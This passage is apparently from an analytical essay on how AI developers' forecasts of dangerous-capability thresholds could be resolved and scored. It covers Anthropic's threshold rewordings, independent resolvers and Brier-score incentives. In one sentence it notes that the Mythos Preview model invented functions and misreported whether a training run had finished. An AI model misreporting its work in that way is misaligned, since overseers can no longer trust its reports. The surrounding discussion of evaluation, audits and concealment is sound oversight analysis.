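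- **Early success stories had shrunk.** Employees made several claims that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. On investigation, each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't substantiate them publicly because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information. The argument about timing is correct, but if a model's effect on research becomes visible only in its successors, nobody can fully settle a forecast about that model on the day of its release.

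The productivity argument depends heavily on how much progress speeds up when researchers' output rises. Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, or about 40-fold. In a simple model where the rate of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some power *e*, that estimate implies that *e* is about 0.19 and that a fourfold increase in output speeds progress up by about 30%. If *e* were 0.5, the same increase would double the rate of progress. Anthropic didn't state its estimate of *e* in the system card, and the fourfold figure is itself staff opinion. METR, which has run randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers, doubts that people can judge such effects on their own work.

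Anthropic based its decision mainly on a more informal observation, that the model didn't seem close to replacing the employees who used it every day. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement by talking to staff and watching how they worked. Anthropic acknowledged that its judgements of what models can do "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results", and that it was less confident about this decision than about any earlier one.

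Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months' work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the employees, but this time it didn't. At most five of 18 gave a worrying answer, compared with five of 16 who initially did for Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, so a survey this small probably can't distinguish between the two.

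The blogger thezvi objects to the whole arrangement in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong enough. Thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process behind such decisions "is breaking down".

Part of Anthropic's defence is that fixed tests work badly. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or be much stricter than the threshold required. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Mythos Preview supports this argument, since it might well have reached the threshold on a test fixed a year earlier while still inventing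 functions and misreporting whether a training run had finished. But if the company drops a test because the model has passed it, outsiders need some other way to check the company's judgement.

Later decisions seem to support Anthropic's position so far. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that progress in AI research abilities was on its expected trendline, and METR's test results were consistent with that. Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, and wrote in September that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers. It did not find a sustained doubling in any of these cases. However, a trendline that included Mythos Preview would be steeper than one drawn before it, so being on the trendline is weaker evidence than it sounds.

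### Thresholds reworded before a decision

The company that applies these thresholds can also rewrite them, and it has sometimes done so shortly before using them:

| Date of change | What changed | Next relevant decision |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic no longer required its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of the model, to stop sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4, released under ASL-3 eight days later |
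| 2 April 2026 | The AI research threshold became "replace all research staff" or "dramatic acceleration" | Mythos Preview, the same month: not reached |
| 26 May 2026 | The threshold for novel biological weapons changed from "significantly help" to replacing scarce specialists | Mythos 5, two weeks later: not reached |
| 8 July 2026 | The AI research threshold excluded cases where overall progress is constant or slowing | Opus 5, later in July: not reached |

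The May 2026 change matters most for forecasts. Under the February wording, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, it judged that the model didn't reach the new threshold, but also thought the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A resolver using the February wording would have had a good argument that the model had reached the threshold.

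Anthropic did not necessarily move the threshold to avoid a result. It had written in April that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave "significant help" by making people more productive, and that it would probably revise the wording. The change also made one part of the threshold easier to meet, because the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far greater harm.

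Anthropic also explained the July change. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, and that AI tools brought it back to normal. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the pace is the same as before. Anthropic doesn't count this as reaching the threshold, because it is trying to detect the start of self-reinforcing AI improvement. This clarification is reasonable, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the clarification settles a disputed case in favour of "not reached", and someone who made a forecast in June might have understood the event differently.

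The May 2025 change concerned safeguards, and Anthropic argued that the threats it had in mind didn't call for protection against insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised another change from the same spring. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning-sign tests for it, by the time it reached the third. It released Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that its current policy did define thresholds for the next level, and that it had a set process for making changes. Its board approves each change, which is a real constraint, but the board is part of the same company and its role isn't to protect forecasters.

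Companies should be free to improve a threshold that turns out to be badly worded. A forecast made under the old wording can still resolve under that wording, as long as someone outside the company is willing to apply it.

### Treated as reached, and found to have reached

Companies often apply safeguards before they know whether a model needs them, as OpenAI did with its High designations. A record of the outcome therefore needs both the date when the developer began treating the model as having reached the threshold and the date when somebody found that it had.

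A developer can treat a threshold as reached well before it judges that a model has reached it, as Anthropic's statements about known biological and chemical weapons show. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action". In April 2026 it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed the current version of the threshold, CB-1. In June and July it treated its new models as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it wrote for the first time that it judged a model, Mythos 5.1, to have them. A forecast could resolve more than a year earlier or later depending on which statement counts.

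Combining the two entries would also penalize caution. Suppose a developer forecasts a 10% chance that its model will reach a threshold this year. In November its tests are ambiguous. Its experts think there is a one-in-four chance that the model has the ability, so the developer applies the safeguards. If applying them counts as reaching the threshold, its Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.81, which would cost it $8 million at the $10 million per Brier point assumed earlier. A developer that had forecast 90% would have the opposite incentive, because it could make its forecast come true by announcing a precaution. With separate entries, neither company's safeguards affect its score.

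A company may never make a finding. Anthropic wrote in its April system card that when the necessary safeguards are already in place, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to its assessment of risk. That is a sensible use of its researchers' time. But if only a finding can settle the forecast and the developer has no need to make one, somebody else has to make it by a fixed date.

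### Experts' forecasts settled by an outside test

Deciding whether a threshold has been reached is much easier when the forecast names a test and an outside group runs it, as one study shows. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Among other things, they predicted when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in laboratory work. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that later tested ChatGPT agent, helped create the test.

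Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030, but SecureBio's results indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. An expert who had given it a 5% chance by then would have received a Brier score of 0.90.

The experts' forecast could be shown to be clearly wrong because it predicted a score on a named test, with a human team for comparison. SecureBio decided the result, rather than the forecasters or OpenAI. It has an interest in people taking biological risks seriously, so it isn't perfectly neutral, but others could in principle check its scoring.

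The study also shows that such a result may settle little. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. That fivefold increase is hard to check, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and still 86% at the higher one. The virology result also did not settle whether OpenAI's own biology threshold had been reached, as the company's precautionary decision on ChatGPT agent showed three months later.

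Forecasters can predict test scores, which are easy to settle but only loosely related to danger, or they can predict whether a threshold will be reached and have independent people judge the result. The second option is worthwhile only if independent judges would sometimes disagree with the developer.

### What independent reading changes in cancer trials

Cancer researchers have long studied a similar problem. Many trials measure how long patients live before their tumours grow by a set amount. The treating doctors read the scans and may know who is getting the new drug. In a blinded central review, independent radiologists read the same scans without knowing which treatment each patient received or what the treating doctor concluded.

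*Blinded independent central review of progression in cancer clinical trials* (Amit and colleagues, 2011) compared local and central readings across 27 randomised trials. The two gave very similar estimates of how well the drugs worked, with a correlation of about 0.95. Readers often disagree about individual patients, but most of the disagreements in these trials made little difference to the comparison between treatments.

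The reason is that a randomised trial compares two groups. If local doctors consistently notice tumour growth 20% too late, true averages of ten months on the new drug and five on the old one will be recorded as twelve and six. Both sets of figures show that the new drug doubles the time before tumour growth. Central review matters more if doctors favour the new drug, which is easier when they know who is taking it, or if there is no comparison group. If a trial with no comparison group tested whether patients on the new drug went an average of at least eleven months without tumour growth, the same 20% error would change the answer from no to yes.

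A capability threshold is more like that last case, because the resolver compares one model with a fixed line. An evaluator who is consistently a little too generous or too strict can change the result. So the reassuring finding from randomised trials doesn't carry over well, and independent judges are probably more useful here, especially for models near the threshold. They would add little for models far from it. For example, an independent panel would almost certainly have agreed that the models of 2023 could not replace Anthropic's research staff.

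Central review also has a weakness that Dodd and colleagues discussed in 2008. When a local doctor decides that a tumour has grown, the patient usually changes treatment and the scheduled scans stop. A central reader who disagrees has no later scans to consult. The same could happen in AI if a developer decides to treat a model as having reached a threshold and then stops testing it. A resolver would need the right to ask for more tests.

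Blinding would be harder for AI but still possible. Judges could read records of several models attempting the same tasks without knowing which model produced each record or what the developer had concluded. One of the models would be an older one that everyone agrees is below the threshold. This would work best for judgements about people using a model. In an independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and novel biological weapons, MCNAIR found that most of Anthropic's decision depended on experts finding weaknesses in the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance. Other experts could read those exchanges blind, although they couldn't blind themselves to a company's overall pace of research.

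### Ways of appointing a resolver

The best-known plan for an independent declaration came from a commercial contract, the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Under it, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

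The advantage of a panel like this is that the two companies wanted different answers, so each had a reason to object to a member who favoured the other. The public has no equivalent representative when a developer makes a safety determination. But the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it could have rejected a false claim of success but could not have acted if OpenAI had failed to announce a real one. With dangerous capabilities, failure to announce is the greater worry. The companies don't appear to have named any members or published the criteria. The panel may also have little left to do, because the companies appear to have revised their deal in April 2026 so that the revenue share no longer depends on OpenAI's technical progress.

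A government institute, such as Britain's AISI or America's CAISI, already has the technical staff, can handle secret information, and could investigate without waiting for a company to declare anything. But its access to models depends largely on developers' cooperation, and a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed isn't neutral. Thezvi also objects that officials who decide whether a safety argument is good enough could use that power as leverage over companies. This is a serious worry about a body that can block releases, but much less so about one that only records whether a forecast came true.

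Forecasting websites have a cheaper way to settle questions that are hard to word precisely. On Metaculus, such a question can name a resolution council, a person or small panel that Metaculus chooses for their knowledge and lack of significant conflicts of interest. On a yes-or-no question, the majority decides. A council can start work as soon as the question closes, but it normally sees only public information. For a question about Mythos Preview, it would have had to decide, without seeing the interviews, whether human research explained the bend in the index.

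The United States takes a different approach to event contracts, which pay out if a specified event happens. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can usually certify for itself that a new contract complies, and the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, can challenge it. Someone therefore has to consider before trading starts whether one party could easily control the result, although the rule doesn't appoint anyone to decide that result. A developer plainly could control the result of a contract on whether it will announce that its model has reached a threshold. Barring the company's staff from trading would remove one motive for manipulation, but the company would still control the announcement.

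| | Appointment | Information | Conflicts of interest | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI panel | By arrangement between the two companies | Potentially confidential material from OpenAI | The companies' interests partly offset each other | No public procedure |
| Government institute | By the government | Tests of its own and secret material, if developers cooperate | National industry and security interests | Possibly the courts, if the decision has legal force |
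| Metaculus resolution council | By Metaculus | Mostly public | Metaculus screens the members | A request to Metaculus to reconsider |
| Event contract | The exchange sets the rules and settles the contract | The source named in the contract | The exchange earns fees, and insiders may trade | The exchange's own procedures, then the regulator or the courts |

None of these would work as a resolver in its current form. A workable one would need the access a government institute has, a panel whose appointment the developer can't control, and a written question like those on Metaculus.

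Anthropic's rules for external reviewers are a good starting point for handling conflicts of interest. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic employees, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. A resolver's rules should also cover shares in a competitor, which these minimum rules don't mention.

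However, Anthropic makes the decision itself, and its reviewers only comment on it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review. It removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive material. The process was also slow. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May (METR, 2026), by which time Anthropic had already assessed a stronger model. The Trust could have requested a review of the August risk report, but thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it didn't.

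A panel would also need a voting rule. Freeman and colleagues designed a prediction market that sets the outcome to the share of judges who say the event happened. If three of five judges say "reached", the outcome is 0.6, and a 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09. If one of the three changes her mind, the score becomes 0.01. Under majority rule, the same change would move the score from 0.49 to 0.09, so a developer would have much more to gain from persuading one judge. The share also records how far the judges disagreed. But forecasters are then predicting what the judges will think, so the usefulness of their forecasts is limited by how good the judges are.

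Freeman and colleagues also recommend assigning judges after trading closes, so that nobody can target them in advance. For a capability forecast, an outside body could publish a list of qualified people and draw five at random after the developer submits its results. Few experts are free of ties to the industry, so the list might be short enough for a developer to guess who would be on the panel.

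Appeals need limits too, because the developer will nearly always have more money and staff than the panel. The developer could have a few weeks to appeal over factual errors or undeclared conflicts of interest, and different judges would hear the appeal. It shouldn't be able to appeal just because it disagrees with the panel about whether uplift is "meaningful", since the panel exists to decide that.

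## One forecast scored under four arrangements

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer believes its next model has a 40% chance of reaching the cyber threshold in METR's template by 31 December. The threshold is based on eight-hour hacking tasks. The 40% is the chance of a "reached" result on a neutral test, meaning one whose settings nobody chose to get a particular result. The developer would prefer "not reached", because reaching the threshold brings costly safeguards.

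### From deposit to score

In the first arrangement, the developer decides everything. It publishes a forecast in January without describing the test. In December its staff choose the tasks, the harness and the budget, run the model and announce a verdict. Assume that in half of such cases, the developer could get either verdict by making these choices differently.

With a pre-registered test, the developer deposits the tasks, the pass mark and the test date in January, so it can't pick a pass mark in December to suit the score. It can still put little effort into elicitation, delay training that would help the model, or deposit a test that is too hard. We assume it can still determine the result in a quarter of cases.

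If an outside group also re-runs the registered test on the same version of the model, weak elicitation and selective reporting are much more likely to be detected. The developer still controls training and chose the test, so we assume it can decide the result in one case in ten.

In the strictest arrangement, an independent body writes the tasks, picks the date, runs the test and declares the result. The developer still trains the model and supplies the version for testing, so we assume it can decide the result in one case in fifty.

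A developer that always pushes for "not reached" gets a "reached" result only in the cases it can't decide. In the earlier model of a steered test, the chance of "reached" is 0.4 × (1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of cases the developer can decide. A developer that plans ahead forecasts this lower probability, *r*, and its expected Brier score is *r* − *r*².

| Arrangement | Share the developer can decide | Lowest chance of "reached" | Expected Brier score | Crossings missed per 100 models | Neutral probability that outsiders could infer |
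|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides everything | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 20 | 0–40% |
| Pre-registered test | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 10 | 7–40% |
| Pre-registered test with re-runs | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.230 | 4 | 29–40% |
| Independent test and declaration | 0.02 | 0.392 | 0.238 | Fewer than 1 | 38–40% |

The last column assumes that outsiders know the share in the second column and that the developer's forecasts match its announcements.

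### Why the weakest arrangement gets the best score

Lower Brier scores are better, so the developer that decides everything appears to be the best forecaster in the table. It also misses the most dangerous models. All four forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the scores differ only because the developer has made the result easier to predict in some arrangements than in others. If the developer never used its control, it would forecast 40% and expect a score of 0.24 in all four arrangements.

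The Brier score depends much more on how predictable an event is than on modest forecasting errors. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives an example for medical researchers. If an event has a 10% chance and the forecaster says 20%, the error worsens the expected score by 0.01. If the event's chance rises from 10% to 20% and the forecast is correct both times, the expected score worsens by 0.07.

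A poor forecaster under a weak arrangement can score better than a perfect forecaster under a strong one. Suppose the developer that decides everything forecasts 45% and then pushes the chance of "reached" down to 20%. Its expected score is about 0.22, which is better than the 0.238 for a perfect forecast of the independent test.

For this reason, nobody should rank scores from different arrangements together. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population and context. Here, that means comparing the scores of forecasters who predicted the same event with the same resolver, such as two outsiders who both predicted the independent body's verdict on this model.

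Skill scores, a common adjustment, don't solve the problem. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes these scores, which measure how far a forecaster improves on a simple baseline, such as always stating the average rate. Suppose half of a developer's models have a 10% neutral chance of reaching a threshold and the other half have a 70% chance. Honest forecasts would improve on the baseline by 37.5%. If the developer can decide half the cases, it can lower the 10% chance to 5% and raise the 70% chance to 85%. Forecasts that allow for this would improve on the new baseline by 65%, so interfering makes the developer seem more skilful.

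### Where the shares could come from

The shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02 are assumptions, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. Their order is also uncertain, because a careless re-run might add very little to a well-designed deposit.

Researchers could estimate them by comparing developers' and outsiders' verdicts on the same model versions. If developers shift verdicts only toward "not reached", *m* is the share of outsiders' "reached" verdicts for which the developer had announced "not reached". Suppose outsiders find that 20 models reached a threshold, and developers had reported two of them as below it. The estimate of *m* would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. To show that *m* is below 2%, researchers would need about 150 such models with no disagreements.

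This estimate would count honest mistakes and bad luck as control, and it would miss any control that developers have but don't use. Having two outside groups test the same models would show how much disagreement to expect when neither has a stake in the result.

Even for ordinary benchmarks, there are few cases where both the developer and an outsider have reported results for the same model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. In the much larger collection behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Developers and outsiders had both reported on just 180 pairs. The developers' entries for those pairs gave none of the basic settings needed for a re-run, so it would be hard to tell why two scores differed.

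When different organisations did report the same measurement, their scores often differed. The gap exceeded 5% in 94 of 181 groups of results (52%), although a broader count of results from more than one party put that share at only 7.2%. Neither figure accounts for chance variation, and a gap would change a verdict only if the pass mark fell between the scores.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) may offer a better starting point. It matches 824 scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models with its own harness, to developers' figures on thirteen benchmarks. Researchers could set a hypothetical pass mark for each benchmark and count how often only one of the two scores passes. But developers usually want high scores on these benchmarks, so any bias might run the opposite way in a test for dangerous abilities.

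### When there is no clean result

Sometimes December will pass without a clear answer. Dropping the forecast from the record would help a developer that avoids tests whose results it expects to dislike. Scoring it for both possible outcomes is better. The 40% forecast scores 0.16 if the model did not reach the threshold and 0.36 if it did, so the record should show "0.16 to 0.36" until someone can settle the question.

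| What happens | What goes in the record |
|---|---|
| Nobody runs the test | The range, with any agreed penalty listed separately |
| The developer withdraws the model | One score if someone tests a stored copy, otherwise the range |
| The developer changes the threshold | One score under January's wording if the old test can still run, otherwise the range |
| The developer applies safeguards as a precaution | The date of the precaution, and the range until a test settles the forecast |
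| Two parties dispute the result | Both verdicts and the range, until the resolver rules |

The specimen deposit described earlier gives a missing test a score of 1. This penalty gives the developer a reason to run the test, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and an outsider who forecast the same event shouldn't receive it.

A developer might withdraw a model for commercial reasons or because early results alarmed its staff. The developer could avoid the problem by forecasting only what will happen "if we test the model", but then it would choose which of its forecasts get scored. As in the example from Boeken and colleagues, nobody would check a forecast whose condition wasn't met.

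If the developer decides everything, it also decides which row of the table applies. For example, it could attribute an unwelcome result to a faulty test and say it will repeat the test next year.

The ranges matter more for a whole record. Suppose a developer has made ten forecasts of 20%. Seven resolved as "not reached", one resolved as "reached", and two are unresolved:

| Treatment of the two unresolved forecasts | Average Brier score |
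|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.115 |
| Best case: neither model reached the threshold | 0.10 |
| Worst case: both models reached it | 0.22 |

The average that leaves them out is close to the best case, even though the worst case is nearly twice as high.

Charles Manski has developed the idea behind these ranges into a general way of handling missing data since 1989, though the basic idea is older, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. Without any assumption about the missing outcomes, the true share of models that reached the threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The width of that range equals the share of outcomes that are missing. Dropping the two forecasts means assuming that they would have turned out like the other eight, which is hard to believe if the developer skips tests when it expects bad news.

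But worst-case ranges can be too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cochran tried them on survey data in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often too conservative. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows the range by limiting how far the unseen cases may differ from the seen ones. In the example, one of the eight settled forecasts (12.5%) came true. If outsiders assume that the rate for the other two was at least that high but no more than 50 percentage points higher, the range narrows to 0.115–0.175. They should publish this assumption alongside the full range, because the developer and its critics will probably disagree about what limit is reasonable.

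### Scoring a date before the event has happened

The EU Code calls for developers to estimate when they will cross a threshold, so when someone wants to score these forecasts, many will still be open. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) addresses the same problem in weather forecasting. If a river has not flooded by the end of a seven-day forecast, the forecast for those seven days should still be scored.

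They fix a cut-off date in advance and add up the Brier scores until then. Suppose the developer had spread its 40% over the year, giving a 10% chance of a crossing by the end of March, 20% by June, 30% by September and 40% by December. If a test each quarter finds that no model has crossed, the four scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.075. If the September test is the first to find a crossing, the scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.36, which average 0.225.

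With continuous checks instead of quarterly ones, the total becomes

∫₀^τ (*F*(*s*) − *O*(*s*))² d*s*,

where τ is the cut-off, *F*(*s*) is the stated chance that the event has happened by time *s*, and *O*(*s*) is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. The developer doesn't have to say whether the remaining 60% means 2028, 2040 or never. Anyone can extend the calculation later if the forecast covers later dates.

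Scoring only the thresholds that models have already crossed would wrongly favour forecasters who always expect crossings soon. Taggart and colleagues show this effect in a simulation of 10,000 products that eventually fail. After four months, about 21% had failed. On those cases alone, a forecaster who consistently predicted failures too early scored 0.237 (lower is better), while one who used the same information correctly scored 0.315. With the cut-off method at six months, the second forecaster did better, scoring 0.232 against 0.275.

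A forecast stated as percentiles can also be scored. In the earlier example, a developer gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a crossing within 4, 10 and 30 months. If the crossing comes later than one of these dates, the penalty is the number of months between them multiplied by the stated probability. If it comes earlier, the penalty is the number of months multiplied by one minus that probability. Time after the cut-off doesn't count. With a cut-off at 12 months and no crossing by then, the penalties are 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 months for the 4-month date, 0.5 × 2 = 1 month for the 10-month date, and zero for the 30-month date, which is after the cut-off.

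The same approach can work for a range such as "one to two years" if the developer says what the range means, for instance a 25% chance of an earlier crossing and a 25% chance of a later one. But Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring function of this kind works for an average expected date, because the average depends on what might happen after the cut-off.

The cut-off also has to stay fixed. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers a question that closes as soon as the event happens, where each forecaster's score is the average over the days it was open. Suppose the event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days, if it hasn't happened already. The honest forecast on the first day is 68%, but reporting 84% gives the best expected score. When the event happens early, the question is open for fewer days, so the first day's forecast counts for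 more of the average.

Sometimes nobody can set the cut-off in advance, for example if a company closes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) provides scoring rules for random cut-offs, but they require the cut-off to be independent of the event, given what forecasters already know. That condition would fail if a developer stopped testing because its model was getting close to the threshold.

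### What each arrangement costs and supports

Stronger arrangements take longer and require the developer to share more, but they let a regulator say more about the result:

| Arrangement | Extra time | Outside access | Effect on secrecy | What a regulator could say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides everything | None | None | None | "The developer reports that its model did not reach the threshold." |
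| Pre-registered test | Weeks of drafting before the test | Little or none to the model | An outside holder keeps the secret tasks | "The developer followed a plan that it fixed before the result," if someone has checked |
| Pre-registered test with re-runs | Weeks or months after the first result | The tested version, the harness and the logs | Outsiders learn the developer's methods | "An outside group repeated the test and got the same result." |
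| Independent test and declaration | Probably months, with some work before the deadline | The version with the fewest safeguards, and enough records to confirm it is the right one | Outsiders handle the model, and the developer doesn't see the tasks | "An independent body found that the model did not reach the stated threshold by the stated date." |

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that even for ordinary benchmarks, independent checks arrive weeks to months after a model's release.

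*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest guide to what a re-run would cost. It proposes four levels of outside audit and loosely estimates the cost of each. A limited audit, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000–600,000. A moderate one, lasting months, might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels could cost several million a year. These audits cover much more than one forecast. A moderate audit includes reproducing a sample of the developer's own tests, so a single re-run should cost less than that audit.

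The estimates also cast doubt on the 2% share. An independent body could run its own test with only the access of a limited audit, but Brundage and colleagues say such an audit can't detect intentional concealment or abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal. Even a moderate audit can miss undisclosed training runs. In January 2026 they considered the next level, with continuous monitoring and full access to the models, very difficult to achieve. Until auditors have something like that access, the developer may be able to decide more than 2% of cases even when an independent body declares the result. A re-run with deep access could even provide stronger evidence than an independent test with shallow access.

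Under any of the four arrangements, a regulator still couldn't conclude that the model is safe, because the result concerns one threshold and one test. A single score wouldn't show that the developer forecasts well, either. Distinguishing a 20% rate of threshold crossings from a 40% rate would take about 36 settled forecasts, or nine years at four a year.

### Using unscored forecasts for planning

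If the developer decides everything, a regulator can still use its forecast to prepare. A 40% chance of a crossing this year is a good reason to book evaluators, write new test tasks and check that the developer's next safeguards will be ready. If the forecast is wrong, the regulator has wasted some preparation, which is much less harmful than relying on a false "not reached".

The EU Code already leans toward leaving forecasts unscored. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the AI Office will treat information about companies' future developments and business activities as "subject to change", which suits a planning document better than a claim someone will grade. Leaving forecasts unscored also removes the incentive to make the test match the forecast, and staff may be more candid if a wrong guess won't count against the company.

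The main objection is that developers might give careless answers, or name late dates to keep evaluators away. A regulator can limit the damage by setting a minimum testing schedule that applies whatever the developer predicts. A high forecast could then add tests to this minimum, but no forecast could reduce it. The regulator could also ask outside forecasters the same question and ask the developer to explain any large difference.
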